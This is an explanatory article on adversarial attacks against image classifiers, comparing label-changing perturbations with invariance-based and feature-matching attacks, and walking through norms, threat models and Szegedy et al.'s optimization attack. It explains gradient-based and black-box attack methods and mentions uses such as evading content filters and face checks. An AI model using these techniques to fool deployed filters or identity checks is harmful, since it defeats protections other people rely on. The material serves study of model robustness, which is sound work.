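# Adversarial attacks that change an image classifier's output, compared with feature-matching attacks that preserve it

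## How an image classifier reaches its answer, and how changes to an image are measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Almost all the classifiers in this field are neural networks, which are programs containing a very large set of adjustable numbers that engineers tune using example pictures. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier's answer differ from a person's.

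Szegedy and colleagues first observed in 2013 that changes too small to see can make an image classifier give a wrong answer, and most research since then has concerned such changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda photograph that the network labels correctly, and an altered copy that looks identical to the human eye but gets a wrong label. A smaller literature studies the reverse, in which the attacker changes what a person sees in the picture while the classifier's answer, and sometimes the internal calculation behind it, stays the same. The two kinds of attack are connected because the usual defence against invisible changes, which is to train a model to keep its answer steady, can also make it keep its answer when the picture's content has changed.

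### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels. Each pixel needs a value for red, green and blue, which makes 30,000 numbers in total. The classifier is a function that maps these numbers to an output that represents "cat" or "dog".

The function works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list, which becomes the input to the next layer. In the simple form given in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), a layer combines a matrix of weights, a list of constants called biases and a fixed non-linear function. The non-linear function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A layer's outputs are called its activations,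 or features, so one image has a different set of features at every layer. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes the features of the inner layers as capturing things like edges, fabrics and structures.

The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier returns the class with the largest probability, here "cat".

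A classifier discards information as it processes an image. ReLU turns both −1 and −3 into 0, adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the label stays "cat" as long as the cat logit remains the largest. Many different pictures must therefore share each output. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call the set of all inputs that give the same result at some stage of the network a pre-image. If two pictures have the same features at one layer, they also have the same logits and label, because the remaining layers do the same calculation on the same numbers. However, two pictures with the same label may have quite different features. A classifier needs to discard some information, because a cat should get the same label whether it is on the left or the right of the frame.

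### The loss and its two gradients

To tune the weights, engineers use the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on a given picture. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy loss, which equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat, 1.41 if it shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a horse. The loss is zero only when the correct class has probability 1.

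Training lowers the average loss over a set of labelled pictures called the training set. Engineers then measure performance on a separate test set because, as Hanada explains, a network could memorize the training pictures and still fail on new ones.

The tool for lowering the loss is the gradient, a list with one entry for each adjustable number. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. In training, the picture stays fixed and the adjustable numbers are the weights, so the algorithm moves every weight a little in the direction that brings the loss down. An attack swaps the roles. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems out in nearly the same notation, with θ for the weights, x for the picture, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the picture:

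- Training: choose θ to minimize loss(θ, x, y).
- Attack: keep θ fixed and choose an allowed δ to maximize loss(θ, x + δ, y).

The attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, called the input gradient, while training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. For example, a model might score a two-pixel image by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding the results. With weights (2, −3) and pixels (0.5, 0.2), the score is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is (0.5, 0.2), the pixel values, and the gradient with respect to the pixels is (2, −3), the weights. Brightening the second pixel by 0.01 therefore lowers the score by 0.03. Both gradients are harder to work out in a deep network, but the backpropagation algorithm can compute them.

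Attackers usually use the training loss as well. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes cross-entropy as the typical choice and states that the success of a gradient-based attack depends on the loss used. An attacker can also take the input gradient of any other smooth enough quantity that the network computes, such as the distance between the features of two pictures.

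### Norms: how large is a change?

The difference between the altered picture and the original, value by value, is the perturbation. A norm condenses it into a single size, and the largest size that an attacker may use is the budget, which papers write as the Greek letter epsilon. Carlini and Wagner list three measures in wide use:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: square every entry of the perturbation, add the squares and take the square root.
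- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, so long as none moves by more than epsilon.

Adding the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) to a four-pixel greyscale image changes three pixels, so L0 = 3. The squares of the changes add up to 0.03, so L2 = √0.03 ≈ 0.173. The largest change to any pixel is 0.1, so L-infinity = 0.1. The perturbation (0.173, 0, 0, 0) has the same L2, but its L0 is 1 and its L-infinity is 0.173. Because an attack can look small in one norm and large in another, a perturbation budget has to specify its norm.

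L0 is not a norm in the mathematical sense, as *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) notes. A norm doubles when the perturbation doubles, but the L0 count here stays at 3. Papers also count colour pixels differently. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed, whereas *Foolbox* (2017), the paper on a software toolbox for testing robustness, counts every changed entry in the list. Recolouring a single pixel can therefore count as 1 or as 3.

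### Pixel scales

Image files commonly store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Many papers, including Carlini and Wagner's, divide by 255 and work from 0 to 1, so switching a greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off is a change of 1.0, not 255. A network may also use its own scale. The tutorial notes *Introduction to adversarial robustness* rescale each picture to a mean of about zero and a variance of about one before it enters the network, and specify that the perturbation should be added to the original picture, before rescaling.

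Subtracting a mean has no effect on a perturbation, because it cancels in the difference between the two pictures. Dividing does have an effect. Here is the four-pixel change again on three scales, supposing that the network's own scale comes from dividing the 0-to-1 values by 0.25:

| Scale | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3 | 0.173 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 255 | 3 | 44.2 | 25.5 |
| Network's own (divided by 0.25) | 3 | 0.693 | 0.4 |

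A file that holds only whole numbers would have to round the 25.5. To keep results independent of the scale, *Foolbox* divides every difference by the width of the allowed range. One of its measures, the mean squared distance, averages the squared differences without taking a square root. For the same perturbation it is 0.0075, so a reader who mistook it for an L2 distance would greatly underestimate the change.

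### Three datasets

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, each with 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs from the web, best known for its annual recognition contest (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Experimenters mostly use a subset with 1,000 classes and roughly 1.3 million training images. Resized to 256 by 256 pixels, as in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), each image has 196,608 values.

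If every value in a picture changes by 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.1 in all three datasets. The L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of values, so it is 2.8 on MNIST, 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and about 44 on an ImageNet picture of that size. An L2 limit that allows large changes to a digit may therefore allow only tiny changes to a photograph. Success on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is also weaker evidence in general, since Yuan and colleagues judge both datasets easy to attack and easy to defend.

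### What the picture really shows

None of these measures captures what a picture shows. For that, researchers use an oracle, which is whatever supplies the true label. Jacobsen and colleagues say the oracle can be a human or the unknown correct function that learning theory assumes. They classify every change to a picture as semantic if the oracle gives the altered picture a different label, or as a nuisance if the label stays the same. Shifting an object sideways or covering part of it would normally be a nuisance.

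In one artificial dataset, the oracle is a formula. Every data point lies on one of two concentric spheres, and its class is the sphere it lies on. Rotating a point about the centre is therefore a nuisance change, and moving it outward from the smaller sphere to the larger is a semantic one. Photographs have no such formula, so in practice people have to judge their class.

Asking people whether an image still shows the same thing is slow and computing a norm is fast, so researchers commonly treat a small norm as a sign that it does. This can fail in both directions. Shifting a handwritten digit one pixel to the right leaves it the same digit, but some values along the edge of the stroke may change by almost the full range, giving an L-infinity change near 1. Closing the two gaps on the left side of a 3 turns it into an 8 while changing rather few pixels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance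 and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls this mismatch distance-oracle misalignment. Carlini and Wagner also acknowledge that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and they leave the search for a good one to later work.

A budget defines a region around the original picture that contains every image the attacker may produce. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) splits this region into an Oracle-Invariant set, whose images keep the original's true label, and an Oracle-Sensitive set, whose images have a different true label. The split depends on the picture, the budget and the oracle, not on any model. The Oracle-Sensitive set is normally empty when the budget is very small, but as the budget grows, the region begins to include pictures of other things.

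Adversarial training is training on attacked images with their original labels, so that the model learns to resist the attack. In the version that Mądry and colleagues teach, each round applies the change within the budget that raises the loss most, then updates the weights on the changed images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a model labels 95 of 100 images correctly and the attack overturns 40 of those, its robust accuracy is 55%, and a stronger attack might lower it. Both terms assume that the original label is still correct for the altered image, which is safe only if no change within the budget alters the correct label.

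### Two ways to disagree with people

A model and a human observer can disagree after a nuisance change, when the person still sees a panda but the model's label switches, or after a semantic change, when the person now sees something else but the label stays the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) attributes the first failure to excessive sensitivity in directions that are irrelevant to the task and the second to excessive invariance in directions that are relevant to it, and treats the two as complementary. Fixing one does not guarantee that the other is fixed. For example, a program that returned "cat" for every picture would be immune to nuisance changes of any size but would miss every semantic change.

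## Two kinds of attack: definitions, goals and threat models

Both failures fit a broad definition of an adversarial example as any input made so that the classifier's label differs from the oracle's. Tramèr and colleagues, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that this definition is hard to work with because it depends on the oracle. Researchers therefore usually start from an image with a known label and limit how much the attacker may change the image.

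### The two definitions side by side

Below, f is the classifier, O is the oracle, x is the original image, x′ is the altered image and ε is the budget. The oracle may also return a "garbage class", written ⊥, for a picture that belongs to no class, such as a scribble that nobody would read as a digit. The classifier has no such option and always has to pick a class. With this notation, Tramèr and colleagues define the two kinds of attack as follows:

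| Condition on | Output-changing attack | Invariance-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | f(x) = O(x) | f(x) = O(x) |
| Model's label | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | f(x′) = f(x) |
| Person's label | none | O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥ |
| Size of the change | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε |

Without the condition O(x′) ≠ ⊥, an attacker could trivially succeed by blotting out the digit completely, as long as the model kept its old label.

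The definition of an output-changing attack assumes that every change within the budget preserves the true label, so O(x′) = O(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. It sets no condition on what a person sees in the altered picture. If the assumption is true, a model that changes its label must be wrong, and nobody has to look at the altered pictures to check. Otherwise, the definition can count a right answer as an error. For example, if the budget is large enough to redraw a 3 as a 5, the attack counts as a success against a model that correctly labels the new picture "5", while a model that still labels it "3" counts as robust despite being wrong.

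The premise holds only if the budget is smaller than the class-changing distance, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people assign the image to another class. This distance varies between images. For example, a 3 whose gaps are nearly closed needs fewer new pixels to become an 8 than a wide-open 3 does. Even a budget below this distance may not be safe, because Tramèr and colleagues leave the garbage class out of the distance, and a smaller change might already make the digit unreadable. When the premise holds, no invariance-based example exists within the budget.

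Two earlier papers use the oracle's label in their definitions of an output-changing attack. Jacobsen and colleagues require the model's new label to differ both from its old one and from the oracle's label for the altered picture. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* requires the oracle's label to stay the same. If the model correctly labels the redrawn picture "5", the attack fails under both definitions. If the model labels it "8", the attack succeeds under Jacobsen and colleagues' definition, because the model's label has changed and is wrong, but fails under the other because the true label has changed too.

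### Invariance without a budget

Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on the size of an invariance-based change. They require only that the original and changed images have different true labels and produce exactly the same result at a chosen stage of the network, which can be an inner layer, the logits or the final label.

If the chosen stage is the final label, there is a trivial attack. Given an image of an 8, the attacker can pick an image of any other digit that the model mislabels as an 8. The model gives both images the same label and a person does not, so the attack meets the definition even though the attacker has not altered any pixels. A model with 99% accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images mislabels 100 of them, and each of those would work against every correctly labelled image of the class the model assigned to it. Such an attack would only measure ordinary test error. Tramèr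 and colleagues, who study the final label, added the budget to rule it out.

Matching an inner layer is a much stricter requirement than matching a label. MNIST has only ten labels, so unrelated pictures often share one, but they would almost never share all ten logits exactly, let alone a whole layer of activations. The attacker normally has to construct the match, which is easy for some classifiers. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* describes a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, using a threshold of 0.5. If an attacker adds strokes of brightness 0.49 to a 1 on a black background, a person may see a 4. The classifier's first step turns the added strokes black, so the rest of the computation is identical for both pictures.

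### One picture, two descriptions

Without a budget, either kind of attack can produce the same altered picture. Suppose people read a picture as a 3 and the model labels it "8". If the attacker started from an ordinary 3, the attack was output-changing, because only the model's answer changed. It was invariance-based if the attacker started from an ordinary 8, since the model kept its answer while people changed theirs. Jacobsen and colleagues call the difference a change of reference. With a budget, the kind of attack depends on which correctly labelled images are close enough to the altered picture to be the starting point.

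The task with two concentric spheres gives an exact example of this. In the version in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, the points have 500 coordinates, the spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. A point with length 1 in the coordinates the classifier uses and 0.83 in the ignored ones has a full length of √(1² + 0.83²) ≈ 1.3, so it lies on the outer sphere, but the classifier measures 1 and labels it "inner". An attacker can reach this point from the inner sphere by adding 0.83 in the ignored coordinates, which changes the true class but not the classifier's output. An attacker can also reach it from the outer sphere by shifting length from the used coordinates to the ignored ones, which changes the output but not the true class. In the paper's experiment,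 output-changing attacks worked only from the outer sphere and invariance-based attacks only from the inner one, so a tester who used only one kind of attack would have found half of the points safe.

Feature-matching attacks have been placed in both categories because the result can be compared with either of two pictures. Such an attack alters picture A until its features approach those of picture B. The result looks the same as A, but its features differ from A's and nearly match those of B, which shows something else. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* classifies the technique as an output-changing attack, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues use it to demonstrate invariance.

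### Targets and minimum sizes

An output-changing attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. The conditions in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) amount to f(x′) ≠ y for untargeted attacks and f(x′) = t for targeted ones, where y is the correct label and t is the chosen wrong label. On ImageNet, an untargeted attacker has 999 wrong labels to choose from instead of one. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so no model can be more robust to untargeted attacks than to targeted ones. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found papers whose results imply otherwise. They call this hardness inversion and take it as a sign that the attack was incomplete, for example because its search got stuck.

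An invariance-based attack can also have a target, which is the label a person would give the altered image. An attacker who starts with a 3 may want people to see specifically a 5, or may accept anything that is clearly no longer a 3. Any class other than the original counts under the definition by Tramèr and colleagues.

Researchers also measure success in two ways. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give a formula for each:

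- Fixed budget: for each test image, find the largest loss that any change within ε can cause, then average over the images.
- Minimum size: for each test image, find the smallest change that produces an adversarial example, then take the average or median over the images.

Suppose the smallest changes that alter the classifier's labels for five images have L-infinity sizes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.20. The median is 0.04 and the average is 0.07. With a budget of 0.03, the attacker can change two of the five labels, so robust accuracy is 60%. With a budget of 0.10, it drops to 20%. The minimum sizes therefore give the robust accuracy at every budget, while a fixed-budget test gives it at only one.

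The size of the smallest successful change and the true robust accuracy usually can't be computed exactly, because that would require searching every allowed change. An attack may find a successful change that isn't the smallest, or find none when one exists. The reported distances and robust accuracy are therefore upper bounds on the true values.

### Hard cases

An ordinary photo that the model mislabels meets neither bounded definition, because both start from a correctly labelled image. This may not matter to an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get the picture wrong. Their example is a phone app that classifies pictures as showing a hot dog or not. Users, presumably with no training in machine learning, fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Many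 defences against small perturbations make this attack easier, because they raise the model's error rate on ordinary pictures.

Random noise belongs to the garbage class, so it can't be an invariance-based example. Noise made from scratch isn't an output-changing example either, because there is no original image. But with pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget as large as 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey. Under the output-changing definition, a changed label would count as a success, even though no label is correct for a grey rectangle.

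Image classifiers can label meaningless pictures with very high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such pictures by artificial evolution. Their program repeatedly mutated a set of images and kept the ones that the network labelled with the highest probability. On MNIST, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce noise-like images that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, noise-like images reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though they passed 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Images built from regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

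These patterns have no original image and no true class, so they fall outside both definitions. The model has to choose some label, so its mistake is its confidence. The oracle's verdict is also less certain than the symbol ⊥ suggests. The "baseball" pattern has red stitching on a white background, and Nguyen and colleagues write that people can often see why an image got its label once they know the class. A person might therefore answer "baseball" if they had to choose from a list, but probably not if they could answer "nothing".

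A patch can produce either kind of attack, depending on where it goes. If it sits beside a goldfinch and the model stops predicting "goldfinch", the attack is output-changing. Such a patch may have a small L0 size but an L-infinity size close to 1. If the patch covers the bird with something recognizable, the true label changes. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photo in which a pineapple has replaced a goldfinch, at an L2 distance of 19 from the original. If the model still predicts "goldfinch", the invariance-based attack has succeeded. "Pineapple" is the correct prediction, but a test with an L2 budget of 19 or more would count it as an error. If the patch is a plain grey square that leaves nothing to recognize, the picture belongs to the garbage class and the attack no longer counts as invariance-based.

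In the clearest invariance-based case, Tramèr and colleagues turn a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels, and overly invariant models still classify it as a 3. This example meets their definition for any L0 budget of 20 or more, but it meets the inner-layer definition of Jacobsen and colleagues only if the features also match.

### Goals: who gains from which answer

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or too easy to refute, the latter because an attacker with no limits could alter the network's weights directly.

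Most people who want to fool a classifier want to change its usual answer. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants a copyright filter to stop recognizing it. The viewers cooperate with the pirate, so they tolerate cropping or a recording of a television screen. Spammers want an advertisement to pass as ordinary mail. People on a list of banned visitors want a camera at the door to miss them. These attacks are untargeted. Impersonation is a common targeted attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. The attackers used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people to try to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently.

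There is much less to report about attackers who want the classifier's output to stay the same. NIST describes attacks on a trained model's predictions as changing them, and its index has no entry for invariance-based attacks. Gilmer and colleagues don't describe an attacker who wants the output unchanged either. Carlini and colleagues say that defences against adversarial examples don't need to cover large changes that alter a picture's meaning.

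An attacker who wants to get banned material past a content filter could use either kind of attack. They could paint the material into an approved picture so that the filter still approves it, or start from a banned picture and disguise it until the filter lets it through. Both routes might produce the same file, and the attacker only cares that people see the banned material and the filter does not catch it. Many real attackers have no original image, since spammers often compose their pictures from scratch, so the distinction between the two kinds of attack hardly applies to them.

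Besides security, Carlini and colleagues list two reasons for this research. The first is to test the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but a determined attacker may find one. The second is to measure how far machine perception is from human perception. Invariance-based attacks mostly serve this purpose, because they show which image changes don't affect a network's output.

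### Knowledge: what the attacker can find out

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but can usually send it images and see its outputs. NIST calls the cases in between grey-box, for example when the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box level, in which the attacker cannot query the model.

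NIST divides black-box attacks by what the model returns:

- Score-based attacks use the probabilities or logits. The attacker can estimate the gradient by changing a pixel slightly and recording how the score moves.
- Decision-based attacks use only the final label. One method takes random steps along the border between two labels and discards the steps that land on the wrong side.

A third option is to train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge and send the resulting pictures to the real target, which often mislabels them too.

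The number of queries is the main obstacle. The simplest way to estimate a gradient takes two queries per pixel value, one with the value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. A single gradient therefore takes 1,568 queries on MNIST and 393,216 for an ImageNet picture of 256 by 256 pixels. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for the whole attack.

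Researchers mostly test defences with white-box attacks, even though few outsiders have full access to the model. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a secret, such as fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and cannot be worked out from the model's outputs. White-box tests are also safer, because a model that resists an attacker with full knowledge also resists one with less, but not necessarily vice versa.

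Invariance-based attacks need a different kind of knowledge. Matching the features of an inner layer normally requires white-box access to the target or to a similar network. An attacker who only wants to keep the final label may need no access at all, but does need information about how people see the image, which is harder to get than information about the network. Tramèr and colleagues generate their invariance-based images without consulting any model. They look for a small change that alters what people see, then check which models' outputs stayed the same. They reuse the same images against every model because human labels are expensive.

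### Capabilities: a budget or a judge

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit, from the most restricted to the least:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an original image and may make only changes that nobody can detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an original image and may change it visibly, but it must still show the same thing.
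- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks real to a person.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries the required content, such as an advertisement.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything.

Of the categories on this list, a norm budget is closest to the indistinguishable one, but it doesn't fit it exactly. Shifting the whole image by one pixel is hard to see, yet the change is large in every norm.

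A perturbation budget lets researchers label altered images without a human judge. In what Gilmer and colleagues call label propagation, an image close to a labelled image inherits its label, so a computer can score millions of altered images automatically. This again relies on the label-preservation premise.

Unrestricted attacks have no limit on how much an image may be altered, so its true class may change too. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, provided that its true class was unambiguous and the model gave it a wrong label with high confidence. Someone must then judge whether the true class is unambiguous. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such tests, bases its definition on the labels that human annotators assign and also limits how noticeable the editing may be.

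Even when an invariance-based attack stays within a budget, the altered image can't be assumed to keep its original label, because the attack succeeds only where that label no longer applies. Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to label their images and counted an attack as successful if at least 70% agreed on the same new label. The other solution is to use a target image. If a 3 is altered until it is almost identical to a known 5, it can be given that image's label. Feature-matching attacks also rely on closeness to a labelled image, since the attacker starts with one labelled picture and stays close to it while copying the features of another.

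### Are norm budgets realistic?

The main objection to norm budgets is that real attackers seldom face them. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes and found no convincing example. In their best-known counterexample, an attacker who wants to fool a self-driving car could knock over a stop sign or put a bag over it, instead of adding the subtle pattern that many papers warn about. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) makes the same objection and argues that large, visible changes are the greater threat.

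The few records of real attacks support them. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimization. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. This evidence is limited because victims are least likely to notice subtle attacks.

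Gilmer and colleagues also showed that defending a model against changes within a budget may protect it from little else. They tested an MNIST model that had been the strongest known defence against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, altering only the background and leaving the digit and a margin around it untouched. People could still read every digit, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second test, they drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. The median number of attempts before the model made a mistake was six.

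Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the norm-budget threat model is "highly limited" but defend it because a precise limit makes results comparable. If a defence is claimed to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack refutes that claim only by succeeding within that limit. Success with a small L-infinity change is worth reporting, but it does not refute the claim. They add that a model which fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, while a model that withstands such changes may still fail against those attackers. They give no experiment for this, but the first claim is plausible when an attacker controls the pixels directly and could make the same small changes. It is less obvious when the attacker has to print a sticker and rely on a camera to capture it.

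Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers, and their positions are closer than they look, because both treat the norm budget as a way to measure rather than a description of real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Goodfellow and two co-authors first proposed norm budgets as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best solutions had not carried over.

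## Finding the smallest change that alters the label: Szegedy et al. and their successors

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, noticed in 2011 that tiny changes to an image could alter a network's answer. In *Christian Szegedy*, an interview with Scale AI, he says he set the examples aside for almost two years, until Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper on odd properties of neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned the assumption that a network that labels a picture correctly will also label all very similar pictures correctly. A little random noise rarely changes the label, which seems to confirm the assumption, so they used optimization to look for exceptions.

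Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached a similar problem from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Their classifiers gave each input a score and labelled it malicious if the score was positive and legitimate otherwise. The attack lowered a malicious input's score by gradient descent, taking small steps in the direction that reduced it fastest while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They did not look for the smallest change, because a defender can stop an input that barely crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. They also added an optional term that pulls the altered input towards known legitimate ones, since an input that scores low but is far from any real data may not evade the actual target classifier.

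Their main test was malware in PDF files, but they also attacked handwritten digits. *AdversariaLib* (2016), a paper on a software library for such attacks, uses an example from their work in which gradient descent alters a 3 until a linear classifier labels it a 7.

### The problem and its approximation

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the closest image that a network assigns to a chosen wrong label. For a classifier f, an image x, a target label l and a perturbation r, the problem is:

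- minimize ‖r‖₂, the L2 length of the perturbation,
- subject to f(x + r) = l,
- with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The condition f(x + r) = l is hard to work with because a label changes abruptly. Almost everywhere, a slight change to a pixel leaves the label as it was, so the label gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The first step is therefore to replace the condition with the loss for the target label, which falls smoothly as the network becomes more confident in l. The attack then minimizes a weighted sum of the two quantities:

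c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel value still between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how heavily the attack penalizes changes to the image. If c is low, the attack makes the network very confident in the wrong label by changing the image more than necessary. If c is high, the image stays so close to the original that the label doesn't change.

In an example with two classes, the target's logit starts 1 below the other and rises by 10 relative to it per unit of perturbation, so any perturbation larger than 0.1 changes the label. With the cross-entropy loss and c = 2, the sum is smallest at a perturbation of 0.239, more than twice what is needed. With c = 4 it is smallest at 0.141, and with c = 4.9 at 0.104. With c = 6 the best size is 0.059, which is too small to change the label, and with c = 8 the best size is zero.

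For each value of c, Szegedy and colleagues minimized the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, which keeps each pixel within its allowed range. L-BFGS is a general optimization algorithm that uses its last few gradients to estimate how the function curves, so it can take better steps than plain gradient descent. They used a line search to repeat the minimization for different values of c. The paper describes this as finding the minimum c that works, but because c multiplies the size of the change, the closest image comes from the largest c that still produces the target label.

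This procedure would find the closest adversarial image if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate dips. A neural network's loss generally has many dips, and L-BFGS settles into one of them. The attack therefore finds an adversarial image, but a closer one may lie in a dip it never reaches.

### Small distortions, and noise for comparison

In the best-known result, Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs of various objects until AlexNet, the large network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled every one "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the differences were very hard to see.

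Distortion here is the root mean square change per pixel value, which is the square root of the average squared change. It equals the L2 length of the change divided by the square root of the number of values, which is 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST digit. Individual pixels may change by much more or less than the distortion.

On MNIST, Szegedy et al. attacked six fairly simple models and measured the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to 0%. It ranged from 0.058, for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, to 0.14, for a linear classifier. The linear classifier was the most resistant, but it was trained with extremely strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and mislabelled 21.2% of the unaltered training images.

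Szegedy et al. also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the distortion that fooled most of the networks. People could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations must therefore work because of their direction, since much larger random changes do much less damage.

### Do the same images fool other networks?

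To test whether an attack exploits a quirk of one network's training, Szegedy and colleagues gave the images made against each of the six MNIST models to the other five. The table shows the percentage of images that each model mislabelled. The three linear classifiers differ only in their weight decay, and the last model classifies digits using features learned by an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input.

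| Images altered against | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, medium | 0.10 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, strong | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 34.4 |
| 100-100 network | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
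| 200-200 network | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14.0 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Nothing (original images) | 0 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Random noise | 0.10 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
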